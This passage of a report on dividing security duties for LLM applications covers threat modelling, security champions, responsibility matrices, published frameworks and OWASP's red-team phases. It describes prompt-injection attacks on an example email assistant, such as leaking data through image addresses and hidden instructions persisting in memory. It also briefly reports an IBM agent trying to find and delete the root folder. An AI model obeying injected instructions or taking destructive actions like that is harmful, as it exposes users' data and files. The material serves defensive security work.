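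This was an exercise on paper, and nobody attacked a working system to see which threats the authors had missed. They left detailed countermeasures for later work. They also excluded excessive reliance on the model's answers, because they assumed those answers were trustworthy. That is a large assumption for a medical assistant, which could harm a patient by giving a made-up dose.

### What happened when companies tried it

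Researchers who know STRIDE well can produce a threat model. In *Incorporating software security*, Weir, Becker and Blair (2022) used workshops with 88 developers at eight organisations to test whether ordinary developers could do something similar. The products were ordinary software, from web shops to connected devices.

The organisers chose to run workshops instead of formal training in threat modelling. In the first, each group played a game in which it chose defences for an imaginary product on a limited budget. In the second, the developers considered their own product and answered a single question: "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" They voted with coloured dots for the most likely threats and the most damaging ones, then picked about four to deal with. A third workshop helped them explain the benefits of security to product managers, who decide how developers spend their time.

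Before the workshops, six of the eight groups weren't assessing threats. Three months later, six groups were assessing them on their current projects, and one of these had made it part of every project. The groups that knew least about security improved most. Workshops had more effect when line managers led them than when developers or security specialists did, but eight groups are too few to say much about why.

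Weir and colleagues concluded that developers can produce adequate threat assessments with minimal guidance. The researchers judged adequacy themselves, without comparing the developers' lists with an expert's or with flaws found later. In one group, the security specialists made the assessment. The results are good evidence that developers can start threat modelling in less than a day, but they don't show how much the developers overlooked. A group that had never heard of prompt injection, for example, would have been very unlikely to list it.

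For *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with a small company whose product resembles the email assistant. The product reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, then uses language models to prepare market reports. The researchers applied three published methods for modelling threats to AI systems and compared the results with the categories in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance.

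Nine of the ten categories were relevant to the product. Two of the methods, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, identified threats in four of them, including prompt injection. The third, a STRIDE-based framework for AI services, covered three and missed prompt injection. None of the three methods identified risks from outside suppliers, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of the system prompt, misinformation, or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than it needs. Excessive agency makes the theft of contracts possible in the email assistant. The researchers counted a match only when it was clear, so another team might have scored the methods more generously. Even so, a product team should check its finished threat model against a list like OWASP's instead of relying on one method to find every threat.

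Seven of the company's developers then read the results. They most valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks of sensitive information. One wrote of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers asked for templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a connection to the ticketing system they already use to track work. They gave the best ratings, including for effort, to ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three methods with its own software. But they based their ratings on a report and had not used any of the methods.

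### Threat models written with a language model's help

A language model might help developers who lack time and security knowledge. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposed a tool for modelling threats to LLM applications early in their development. The researchers, at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden, designed it with an unnamed industrial partner to reduce the time that threat modelling takes and the number of security experts it requires.

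ThreMoLIA follows the same steps as a human team. It starts from a data-flow diagram, applies lists of known threats such as STRIDE, OWASP's list and MITRE's ATLAS, and suggests defences. The design has four main parts:

- A data collector gathers requirements, design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models. After release, it can also take in monitoring data.
- A retrieval system picks out the material relevant to the application and gives it to the language model.
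- A prompt builder combines this material with standing instructions and the user's request. It has to work for people with very different levels of security knowledge.
- A quality checker tests the format and content of the result and gives it a "health score".

When developers add a component to the application, the tool would regenerate the threat model for the team to review. This would address a common problem with written threat models, which go out of date as developers keep working.

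The 2025 paper set out a plan but reported few results. In an early trial, the researchers described a simple LLM application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for a threat model. The chatbot asked whether to cover the whole system or one component, and which list of threats to follow. This encouraged the researchers to continue, but they didn't measure the quality of the chatbot's answers.

The same group, with colleagues from the telecommunications company Ericsson, later tested ThreMoLIA on two applications deliberately built with flaws for security practice (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*). One was a cloud system with seven known flaws, and the other was a banking application with 63, ten of them in its AI customer-support service. The researchers gave ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, descriptions and diagrams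 of each application but not the lists of flaws. They gave the same representation of each system to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE without a language model. An expert then counted the known flaws that at least one predicted threat described.

ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool did well on conventional problems such as session management, but missed all ten flaws in the AI service, which ThreMoLIA found. On the bank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 flaws from the diagram alone, and 58 when the researchers added more documentation and merged the results of two set-ups.

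This is an impressive result for a tool that was given only design documents. But the measure favors long lists, because predicting threats that don't matter doesn't lower the score. The researchers say that an automatic check removes invented threats, and they regard the rest as valid even when the application has no matching flaw. A developer would still have to read them all. The two applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce that risk. They didn't test whether a product team could use ThreMoLIA with less help from specialists, which was the original aim.

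Other results are less encouraging. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports on how well eight language models, in 52 configurations, assigned threats to STRIDE categories. Models adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity didn't consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, but not by enough for reliable threat modelling. The task differs from ThreMoLIA's, since a tool can describe a real flaw and still put it in the wrong category, which does little harm if somebody fixes the flaw. For now, language models seem useful for producing a first draft of a threat model, but developers should add what they know about the product before anyone relies on the draft.

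### How security staff can help

Under this approach, the security team has to share its knowledge with developers who are busy with other work. The best-known way to do this is to have a security champion, a member of the product team who has some security training and keeps in touch with the security team. OWASP recommends champions because security teams are so much smaller than development teams. Under OWASP SAMM, the foundation's model for assessing software security, champions should receive training, brief both teams regularly and review the results of outside tests before these go into the developers' backlog. For the email assistant, the champion would notice when a colleague was about to connect the model to the sending function.

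A champion can't answer every question, so the security team may also hold office hours, when any developer can ask one without arranging a formal review. A developer might ask whether file search can use a shared account, and learn in five minutes that a shared account would let every employee search everyone's files. In a design review, which is more thorough, a security engineer reads the threat model, questions the developers about it and agrees with them on what to change.

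Joint workshops suit problems that involve several specialisms. A developer, a machine-learning engineer and a security engineer can draw a diagram of the assistant together and decide who will filter incoming text and who will test the model. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which covers ordinary software, also describes placing security staff in development teams and having developers run the automated tests that the security team used to run.

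The security team can spare developers some decisions by giving them approved components, such as a display function that removes links and outside images from a model's answers, or a file search that always applies the user's own permissions. NVIDIA's red team kept finding the same few mistakes in different applications, and a shared component would let a company correct such a mistake once. Black Duck recommends a related practice for AI, a board that approves and maintains secure design patterns. A fault in a shared component would affect every product that used it, so shared components deserve more testing than any single application.

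How security staff help also matters. According to *DASP* (2022), which also covers ordinary software, security specialists believe that most developers see them as bearers of bad news. Developers were more willing to adopt security practices if they could shadow specialists and watch them handle real problems. Weir and colleagues describe an earlier project in which a consultant tested a product and held a workshop for 37 of the people working on it. The results were disappointing, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions. Training may also work better in small amounts. In the sixteenth edition of BSIMM, Black Duck reports that companies with more mature programmes are replacing general classroom courses with guidance for particular roles during daily work.

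### Whether champions change anything

Advocates most often quote figures from BSIMM. Synopsys, which published the fourteenth edition, reports that companies with champions scored 25% higher on average than companies without them. In the fifteenth edition, 92% of the top-scoring companies had champions, according to Information Security Buzz.

These scores count the security activities that assessors observe at a company, not flaws or break-ins. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* reports that higher-scoring companies generally have older security programmes. A company that has spent ten years on software security is likely to have champions and many other security activities, so the champions may account for little of its score. Synopsys and Black Duck also have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell security products and services.

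*Security Champions Without Support* (Gutfleisch, Schöps et al., 2023) reports more mixed results from a closer study. The researchers followed the appointment of champions at a large e-commerce company with five development teams. They used OWASP SAMM to measure which security practices each team adopted, and interviewed 15 champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between the teams, as did the champions' knowledge and commitment, but the champions agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support. The researchers concluded that champions also need resources and backing from the whole organisation.

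That study covers one company and ordinary software, and it too measured practices, not flaws. Neither it nor BSIMM shows how many weaknesses a champion would prevent in an LLM application. The interviews do suggest that, before announcing the programme, managers can take the cheap precaution of giving champions time for the role and a named specialist to call.

### What developers overlook in their own designs

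One objection is that developers will miss flaws in their own work. Someone who believed a function was safe when writing it will probably still believe it when drawing the diagram. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people using STRIDE were prone to miss threats. The developer's admission that the team wouldn't have caught leaks through cloud services also supports the objection directly.

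The email assistant's threat model above has such a gap. Withdrawing file search and the sending function wouldn't stop an attack like the one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which leaked confidential data in the address of an image. The prompt would still contain the employee's other emails, and the employee's software might fetch the image automatically. Removing links from summaries wouldn't necessarily remove images. The diagram ends at the employee's screen and shows no flow from there to the internet, so the team never asked what data might leave that way.

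Supporters of this approach reply that developers can use their knowledge of the design to write the threat model, then have it reviewed by a specialist who knows the mistakes other teams have made. Someone who has seen the image trick before would quickly notice the missing flow, and could review several designs in the time it takes to attack one product. Microsoft, for example, reviews far more AI products than its red team can attack.

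I think this answers most of the objection, provided that the reviewer looks for what is missing as well as checking what is there.

It is easier to judge whether an analysis is complete with a written account of the product than with a diagram alone. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes helped people do this more than the data-flow diagram did.

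A design review can't find a fault that exists only in the running product. A diagram of Microsoft's video application would have shown a box labelled "video processing", without revealing that the FFmpeg it used was outdated. Developers can find some of these faults with automatic checks, but somebody has to attack the finished application to find others.

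## Third view: written rules assign the duties and gate the release

A third approach is to write down who does each task and hold back the release until the product team has shown that the work is finished. The rules can assign attacking the product to a specialist red team, to the developers or to both, so this approach is compatible with the other two. Its supporters care most about whether each job is clearly assigned and whether someone can stop a launch when a job isn't done.

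### The case for written rules

Suppose the outside provider replaces the model behind the email assistant, and the company hasn't said who should repeat the injection tests. The developers assume the machine-learning engineers will do it, since they chose the model. The machine-learning engineers assume it is security work. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the security team hasn't heard about the new model, so nobody runs the tests.

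Weaknesses in the connection between a model and the surrounding code are especially easy to miss this way, because no single specialty covers them. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* recommends giving each AI system's risks a clear owner and assessing them as part of deployment, not after launch.

Rules can also give the security team authority. A security engineer who can only advise has to persuade a product manager with a launch date to worry about an attack that hasn't happened yet. A release gate is a check that a product must pass before launch, so the product manager has to satisfy the security team. NVIDIA used this power to block the application that ran model-written Python. A gate can also affect products it never blocks, because developers who must show test results before launch have a reason to start testing early.

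Finally, a rule can require a threat model for every AI product, even at a company like Microsoft, whose red team can attack only a minority of its AI releases.

### A responsibility matrix for the email assistant

Companies often record these duties in a responsibility matrix, or RACI matrix, named after its four roles. The responsible person does the work. The accountable person approves it and answers for the result. Those consulted give advice beforehand, and those informed hear about the decision afterwards. Several people may be responsible for a task, but only one should be accountable, because two accountable people can each leave the task to the other.

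The matrix below is an illustration and doesn't come from any published standard. A real one should give people's names as well as their job titles.

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Developers | Lead developer | Security team, responsible-AI staff | AI red team |
| Choice of model, including replacements | Machine-learning engineers | Product manager | Developers, security team, model provider | AI red team |
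| System prompt | Developers | Lead developer | Machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI staff | Security team |
| Tool permissions | Developers | Security engineer for the product | Product manager | AI red team |
| Red teaming | AI red team | Head of the AI red team | Developers, responsible-AI staff | Product manager, security team |
| Launch decision | Product manager, who gathers the evidence | Head of security | AI red team, responsible-AI staff | Developers |
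| Monitoring | Security team | Head of security | Developers, machine-learning engineers | Product manager |
| Incident response | Security team, developers | Head of security | Model provider, responsible-AI staff | Senior managers, affected employees |

The second row assigns the machine-learning engineers to repeat the injection tests when the provider replaces the model. The security team hears about the new model before the assistant starts using it.

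Some of the other choices in this matrix are debatable. A developer who wanted the assistant to send messages would write the code, but the security engineer would have to approve the permission. The company could make the lead developer accountable instead. Decisions would be faster, but the person making them would report to managers who mainly want new features.

Making the head of security accountable for the launch is a strong form of release gate. Many companies would rather leave the decision to the executive who runs the business and give the head of security a veto. RACI has no letter for a veto, so the company would have to write down separately who can overrule it, and could require that person to accept the risk in writing.

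Of all the duties, incident response is the one a company most needs to assign in advance. OWASP's guide to AI incidents (2025) includes mapping responsibilities as part of preparation. If the assistant starts sending contracts to strangers at two in the morning, the security engineer on duty needs to know who may switch off the file search.

A matrix doesn't give anyone the time or skill to do the work. It also can't make another company's staff accountable, so the model provider is listed only as consulted. The company needs a contract to place duties on the provider.

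### Duties in the published frameworks

Governments and industry groups have published several lists of such duties. Most divide the duties between organisations rather than between teams within one, so a company still needs its own matrix.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) gives NIST's recommendations for three kinds of organisation. Model producers develop models, system producers build software that uses them, and acquirers buy products that contain them. For the email assistant, the outside provider is the model producer and the company is the system producer. The recommendations (SP 800-218A) supplement version 1.1 of NIST's general framework for secure software. NIST took comments on a draft successor to that framework, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), until January 2026.

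Booth and colleagues recommend that each organisation define security roles for model development, model operations and data science, train people for those roles and obtain a commitment from senior management. A qualified person who had no part in the design should review it, alongside automated checks. The organisation should test any model it acquires before using it, and retest models after retraining them or adding data sources. The organisation decides which team does each task.

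A release gate fits into this scheme, because organisations should also set criteria for security checks and collect the information needed to apply them. But Booth and colleagues rank the gate below the work it is supposed to check. They give medium priority to setting the criteria, low priority to collecting the information, and high priority to defining roles, threat modelling, independent design review and testing. They also leave the deployment and operation of AI systems out of scope, so a company needs another source for much of the last two rows of the matrix.

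The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers AI systems from design to disposal. It defines three main roles, and one organisation can hold all of them at once. Developers create or adapt a model or system, System Operators deploy one in their own infrastructure, and Data Custodians control data permissions and integrity. In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

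| Duty | Role | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats, and look again when a setting changes | Developers and System Operators | Requirement |
| Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Developers and System Operators | Requirement |
| Repeat evaluations of released models before using them | Developers and System Operators | Requirement |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts | Developers | Recommendation |
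| Test everything before releasing it to operators or users | Developers | Requirement |
| Test before deployment, with the Developers' support | System Operators | Requirement |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Developers and System Operators | Recommendation |
| Log what the system and its users do | System Operators | Requirement |
| Write, test and maintain an incident plan | Developers and System Operators | Requirement |

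A company that builds and runs its own email assistant is both Developer and System Operator, so every duty in the table falls on it. The Code doesn't specify whether the company's product team or security team should carry them out.

The company would also need to look beyond the Code's examples of threats. The provision on threat modelling mentions data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data). These matter to a company that trains models, but the main danger to the email assistant is indirect prompt injection, which the UK government mentions in its introduction but not in that provision.

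In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan for a code and a later standard, and each principle had the support of at least 83%. This suggests that organisations find the duties acceptable, but it isn't evidence that the duties prevent attacks.

The standard came from ETSI, a European standards organisation. It first published the requirements as a technical specification, then consulted national standards bodies in more than 30 countries, according to its *A world first* (2026). ETSI adopted the result as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (ETSI, 2026) has the same 13 principles as the Code, in the same five phases. ETSI also offers a guide with worked examples, including a hospital chatbot, and guidance on assessing whether a system meets the standard.

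### The model provider and the application builder

The model provider and the application builder each control part of the defence, so rules also have to divide the work between them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US cyber agency CISA led work on the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, published in November 2023 and endorsed by 19 international partners. The agencies want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain, who often can't see or assess the risks. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* lists these guidelines and the UK Code as foundations of the ETSI standard. In its Secure AI Framework, Google similarly divides the work between model creators, who train models, and model consumers, who build products with them. Google also helped found the Coalition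 for Secure AI, an industry group that works on shared responsibility.

Providers can't take responsibility for everything, because training doesn't reliably stop prompt injection. Under the UK Code, a Developer that can't resolve a threat must tell the System Operator, which must then tell users. For the email assistant, the provider would warn the company that the model may follow instructions in a stranger's email. The company would add this to its threat model, limit the assistant's functions and tell employees that a stranger can influence a summary.

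Changes to the model need a similar handover. The UK government recommends that developers help operators evaluate a new version, for example by giving them an early preview or keeping separate versions available. The company could then stay on the old model until it had tested the new one. The tests on the mock ticket site showed that a company that skipped this step could lose a protection it didn't know it had.

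The parties can write their division of labour into a contract. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that specifies who is responsible for each practice and how each party will show that it has met its responsibilities. A large bank may be able to negotiate such an agreement, but a small firm will usually have to accept a model provider's standard terms. The firm should still read those terms and take responsibility for every task the provider hasn't promised to do.

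### Which documents are binding

Most of these documents are voluntary. The UK Code is voluntary even where it uses the word "shall", and organisations outside the US government can choose whether to follow NIST's recommendations. The joint guidelines, Google's framework and OWASP's publications don't bind anyone either.

ETSI's standard has a more formal status. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have that obligation, but a contract can make any of these documents binding on them, for instance if a customer refuses to buy software that doesn't meet the standard.

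The EU AI Act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws, is binding. ETSI intends its standard to help companies meet the Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An assistant that only summarises office email would probably not count as high-risk.

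The Act uses different names for the roles. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's guide to the UK Code, matches Developers to the Act's "providers" and System Operators to its "deployers". A "provider" in this sense can be the builder of an application or the company that trained the model. A security team should therefore check the definition before assuming that a duty assigned to "the provider" belongs to somebody else.

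A company that follows several frameworks may have to show the same work several times. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) can reduce the repetition because it matches 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

### Eight phases of a red-team exercise

A rule that somebody must red team the assistant does not specify what the exercise involves or whose help the testers need. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides an exercise into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when OWASP released a draft for comment in July. The list below applies the phases to the email assistant. The choice of teams is illustrative and does not come from OWASP.

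1. Planning and scoping. The testers set their objectives, assemble the necessary skills and agree on rules for the attack. The product manager helps them decide which harms matter most, and the developers supply a test copy with invented mailboxes. The security team needs to know about the exercise so that it doesn't mistake the test for a real attack.
2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting. The testers study how the assistant behaves and what defends it. For example, the way it refuses an unsafe request may reveal which family of models it uses. The red team can do this alone. The developers could simply tell them, but then nobody would learn how much a stranger could find out.
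3. Surface mapping. The testers chart every point where someone could reach or influence the assistant, together with its trust boundaries and data flows, and compare the map with lists of known threats. They need the developers most here. If the developers' threat model stops at the employee's screen, this is a chance to add the missing flow from the screen to the internet.
4. Exploitation. The testers try prompt injections, jailbreaks, planted documents and instructions hidden in images. The AI red team leads, with help from security testers who know the ordinary code.
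5. Persistence and escalation. The testers find out whether an attack can outlast one conversation and whether it can push the assistant into forbidden actions. If the assistant kept notes on each employee's preferences, a hidden instruction might get into the notes and alter the next day's summaries. Security engineers can tell the testers what each account is able to reach.
6. Post-exploitation and impact. The testers establish what data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is. The product manager knows which contracts are confidential, and the responsible-AI staff can judge harmful answers.
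7. Evaluation and reporting. The testers score the attacks in a way that others can reproduce, and write up the results for engineers, executives and compliance staff. Machine-learning engineers can help to design the measurements.
8. Post-engagement and remediation. The developers repair the weaknesses and turn each successful attack into an automatic test that runs whenever they change the code. The security team writes a rule to detect the same attack in the live product.

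The scoring in the seventh phase can change how serious a finding looks. One measure NeuralTrust lists is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Suppose an emailed injection works on 5% of attempts, which a product manager might consider tolerable. If the attempts are independent, a stranger who sends 20 of these emails has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

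The manual's phases cover one exercise, and a company has to decide when to repeat it. The red-teaming guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, provides for exercises both before and after release.

### Evidence instead of a completed form

A common objection to written rules is that they encourage people to do the minimum. A launch form might include the question "Have you tested for prompt injection?" A developer who has tried three prompts from a website can truthfully tick "yes". The form makes matters worse, because the security team believes someone has dealt with the risk and moves on to other work. Booth and colleagues warn that their own recommendations are "not a checklist to follow", but a busy company can easily use them as one.

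Supporters can reply that a gate doesn't have to accept a form. It can require evidence of testing, which NIST calls an artifact. For the email assistant, the product team might have to submit:

- the emails it used as attacks, and the number of times it sent each one
- the exact model, system prompt and tool permissions that it tested
- the logs of what the assistant did, including any attempt to use a function
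- a second set of results for each weakness that it claims to have repaired.

A reviewer who had no part in the design could then repeat a sample of the attacks. This is harder to fake than a ticked checkbox, and most of it would be useful to the developers anyway.

The product team could still choose attacks that it expects the assistant to withstand. The red team can make this harder by keeping some test emails secret until the review. Evidence also goes out of date. The UK government recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again, so the gate should apply when the company changes the model or adds a function, as well as at the first launch. The company also needs a way to withdraw a release after launch. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

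All this takes reviewers' time. If every change to a system prompt has to wait two weeks for approval, developers will start describing their changes as minor to avoid the delay. The company can ask for more evidence where the danger is greater, using the three factors that OWASP suggests for classifying AI systems: how independently the system acts, how sensitive its data is and how much harm it could do. An assistant that only displays summaries might need automated tests and a short review, while one that can search files and send messages would need a full red-team exercise.

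It is less clear how much testing is enough. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements in AI security. Specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits and could profit from both improvements, although the paper discloses this and was independently reviewed. The rankings suggest that experts consider the existing specifications inadequate. For now, how well a release gate works depends on whether the reviewer can tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

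## Do developers know the risks and accept responsibility for them?

A company can leave security mainly to its product teams only if developers can recognise weaknesses and see fixing them as their job. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed practitioners about this since at least 2020. The earliest studies covered machine learning in general because few companies had LLM applications at the time. They included attacks such as poisoning, evasion (altering an input so that a model misjudges it) and model stealing (copying a model by sending it many queries), but not prompt injection.

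### Before LLM applications were common

For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the organisation's systems. Respondents at all 28 said that AI security mattered to their business, but only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst called such attacks "futuristic" and worried more about fraudulent emails and malware.

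Ten of the organisations used models hosted by a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to supply algorithms that could withstand attack. Similarly, many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries, such as TensorFlow, were already secure because large companies had released them. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields, such as banking and healthcare, so organisations in general probably knew less about the risks.

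That study left out start-ups. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) examined them through 15 interviews in Europe. Participants drew the system they worked on and marked where someone might attack it. Four of the 15 passed responsibility for attacks on machine learning to somebody else, and one of them called it a "concern of the other teams". Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability. One, who worked in medicine, couldn't see what anybody would gain by fooling the model. Participants showed no such doubt about ordinary threats such as stolen passwords.

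Some also confused the two kinds of threat. When the researchers mentioned backdoors in models, one participant thought of malicious Python packages. But many participants described whole workflows, with several models and the software around them, whereas academic researchers usually study one model in isolation. This habit is useful when building LLM applications, where the worst weakness may lie in the connection between the model and the rest of the system. Fifteen interviews can reveal these ways of thinking, but not how common they are.

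Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed a larger sample of 139 practitioners using an anonymous questionnaire. While 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% reported knowledge of security and 28.7% of machine-learning security. These figures may be too high, because nine other people declined to take part after seeing the questionnaire, as they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field.

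Participants who knew about machine-learning security were more concerned about individual attacks. Training might therefore make developers take attacks more seriously, although people who were already worried may have been more likely to seek it. Organisations tended to have more defences if they had already experienced an attack, expected one soon or had used machine learning for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference.

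About half of the participants thought an attack was unlikely in the next 12 months, and they may have been right. Only five described an incident that the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning, and two of them doubted that anyone had caused it on purpose. A developer who ignored poisoning in 2022 may have been setting sensible priorities, but ignoring prompt injection in an assistant that reads email from strangers would be harder to defend.

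### Work that nobody had assigned

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, asked why so few companies defended their models. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks. Only one, who worked for a defence contractor, had colleagues who specialised in machine-learning security.

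Participants seldom knew about the attacks, partly because nobody had asked them to learn. They learned what their projects, employers and degree courses required, and the clients and managers who wrote those requirements seldom knew about the attacks either. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. One participant had taken extra courses to satisfy large clients, which suggests that clients could have prompted the right training if they had known what to ask for.

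Responsibility was also unclear. One participant said that no particular person was responsible for security. Some people acted anyway, such as a participant who removed private information from a data set without being asked. Others kept to the tasks their employers had given them. They assumed that the security programmer, the web developers, the IT staff or the company owner would deal with attacks, often without considering whether those people knew anything about machine learning.

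One participant, a data scientist, built models for a bank. Clients could send inputs to the models and receive predictions. The participant wasn't very worried, because the security team would be the "first line of defense", but also described that team as isolated and said the two groups had never worked on a project together. A client with permission to use a model may be able to extract some of its training data by querying it, and ordinary security measures won't prevent that. The data could therefore be exposed even if each group did its own job well.

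The teams that built different parts of the same system often didn't know each other either. Several participants didn't know how colleagues had collected or checked the data they used, and some assumed it was safe because it came from inside the company or from a client.

Even participants who liked the idea of defending their models saw reasons not to. Projects were short, experts were expensive, and some defences made models less accurate. One participant said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt instead of the modellers.

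Freelancers may have less contact with a company's security staff than permanent employees do, and Mink and colleagues set out to identify barriers rather than measure how common they were. Their figures for awareness are probably out of date for LLM applications, because developers can now consult public lists of weaknesses such as OWASP's. The organisational problems may have lasted longer, because reading about prompt injection doesn't put developers in contact with the security team or settle which of the two groups should test for it.

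### Newer evidence on what developers know

Developers and security staff can also misunderstand each other because they use words differently. In interviews reported in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), people who build AI-based software interpreted "AI safety" in terms of concrete failures in their own products, such as made-up answers, privacy leaks, bias and unreliability. A security engineer who asks whether the email assistant is "safe" might therefore get an honest answer that covers invented deadlines but not hidden instructions. It would be better to ask what a stranger's email could make the assistant do.

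Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Professionals with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but the researchers found no such link for a machine-learning background. Companies may therefore be unable to rely on their machine-learning engineers to raise these risks unprompted.

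The evidence for this difference is weak, though. The researchers compared p-values, which give the probability of seeing an association at least as strong if only chance were at work. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for their two measures of security background, and 0.101 and 0.056 for their two measures of machine-learning background. The results of 0.035 and 0.056 are just on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05, and with 12 people, one different answer might have moved either of them across it. The researchers also recruited partly at a conference for women in cybersecurity, where people are likely to care about security already.

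The students tried two capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players exploit a system to reveal a hidden code. In one, they fed misleading text to a bakery's chatbot until it confused one product with another. Afterwards, more students rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students were already security or puzzle enthusiasts, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much an average developer would learn. Because the professionals and students answered different questions, their answers can't be used to judge whether industry or academia understands the risks better. Still, the exercise would be easy to copy. A company could give its developers an hour to trick a test version of the email assistant into sending a contract to a stranger.

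### Thirty-five developers of AI agents at IBM

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them built AI agents, applications in which a model chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal using tools. The email assistant would be an agent if it could decide for itself to search files and send messages.

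Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They then drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, possible consequences and the defences against both. The interviews therefore produced accounts of actual work as well as general opinions.

Many participants knew the main security risks. Fourteen described leaks of confidential or personal information, and ten described attacks on the tools and data an agent can reach. A developer of a banking agent wanted to protect every step from prompt injection. However, nine participants said agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, so they had to rely on their own judgement. One blamed a shortage of senior colleagues who had built agents, and said "there's no one ready to take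 the responsibility". In another case, the cybersecurity team flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the other files and folders on a computer.

Participants also explained what made it difficult to reduce a risk.

| Obstacle | Participants who described it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 |
| A less capable or less useful agent | 12 |
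| Competition with other business priorities | 10 |
| Too little time | 9 |
| Higher running costs | 6 |
| Different priorities in different teams | 6 |

The interviews covered risks of every kind, including inaccurate answers, so these counts don't apply to security alone. Developers had to keep maintaining their defences after launch as new prompt injections appeared. Defences could also remove what made a product attractive. One participant said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes.

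The 15 participants with limited ownership described risks in components that other teams had built, or risks they considered outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and promised only to make the agent's results as reproducible as possible. This developer considered the rest the organisation's responsibility and called regulation "not really my concern".

That isn't necessarily negligent, since a company may well prefer its lawyers to interpret the EU AI Act. The danger is that a developer leaves a problem to "the organisation" when nobody there has the job of dealing with it. IBM had an AI ethics board and software for governing AI at the time, but Lee and colleagues didn't assess how well these covered the risks of agents. So we can't tell from their interviews whether IBM had failed to assign the work or had assigned it without every developer knowing.

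It can also be hard to work out whose component failed and who is responsible, as one participant found with a product that combined agents from several teams. Participants disagreed about the user's share of the blame. One thought an office worker should answer for a tool that worked badly, while another argued that a company wouldn't want to dismiss an employee for an agent's mistake.

### A flaw in another team's tool

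One IBM developer's agent depended on a tool that another team had built. The tool's code introduced a vulnerability, but the developer said fixing it was "not a priority" for the other team. The developer's team didn't own the code, so it had to look for a workaround.

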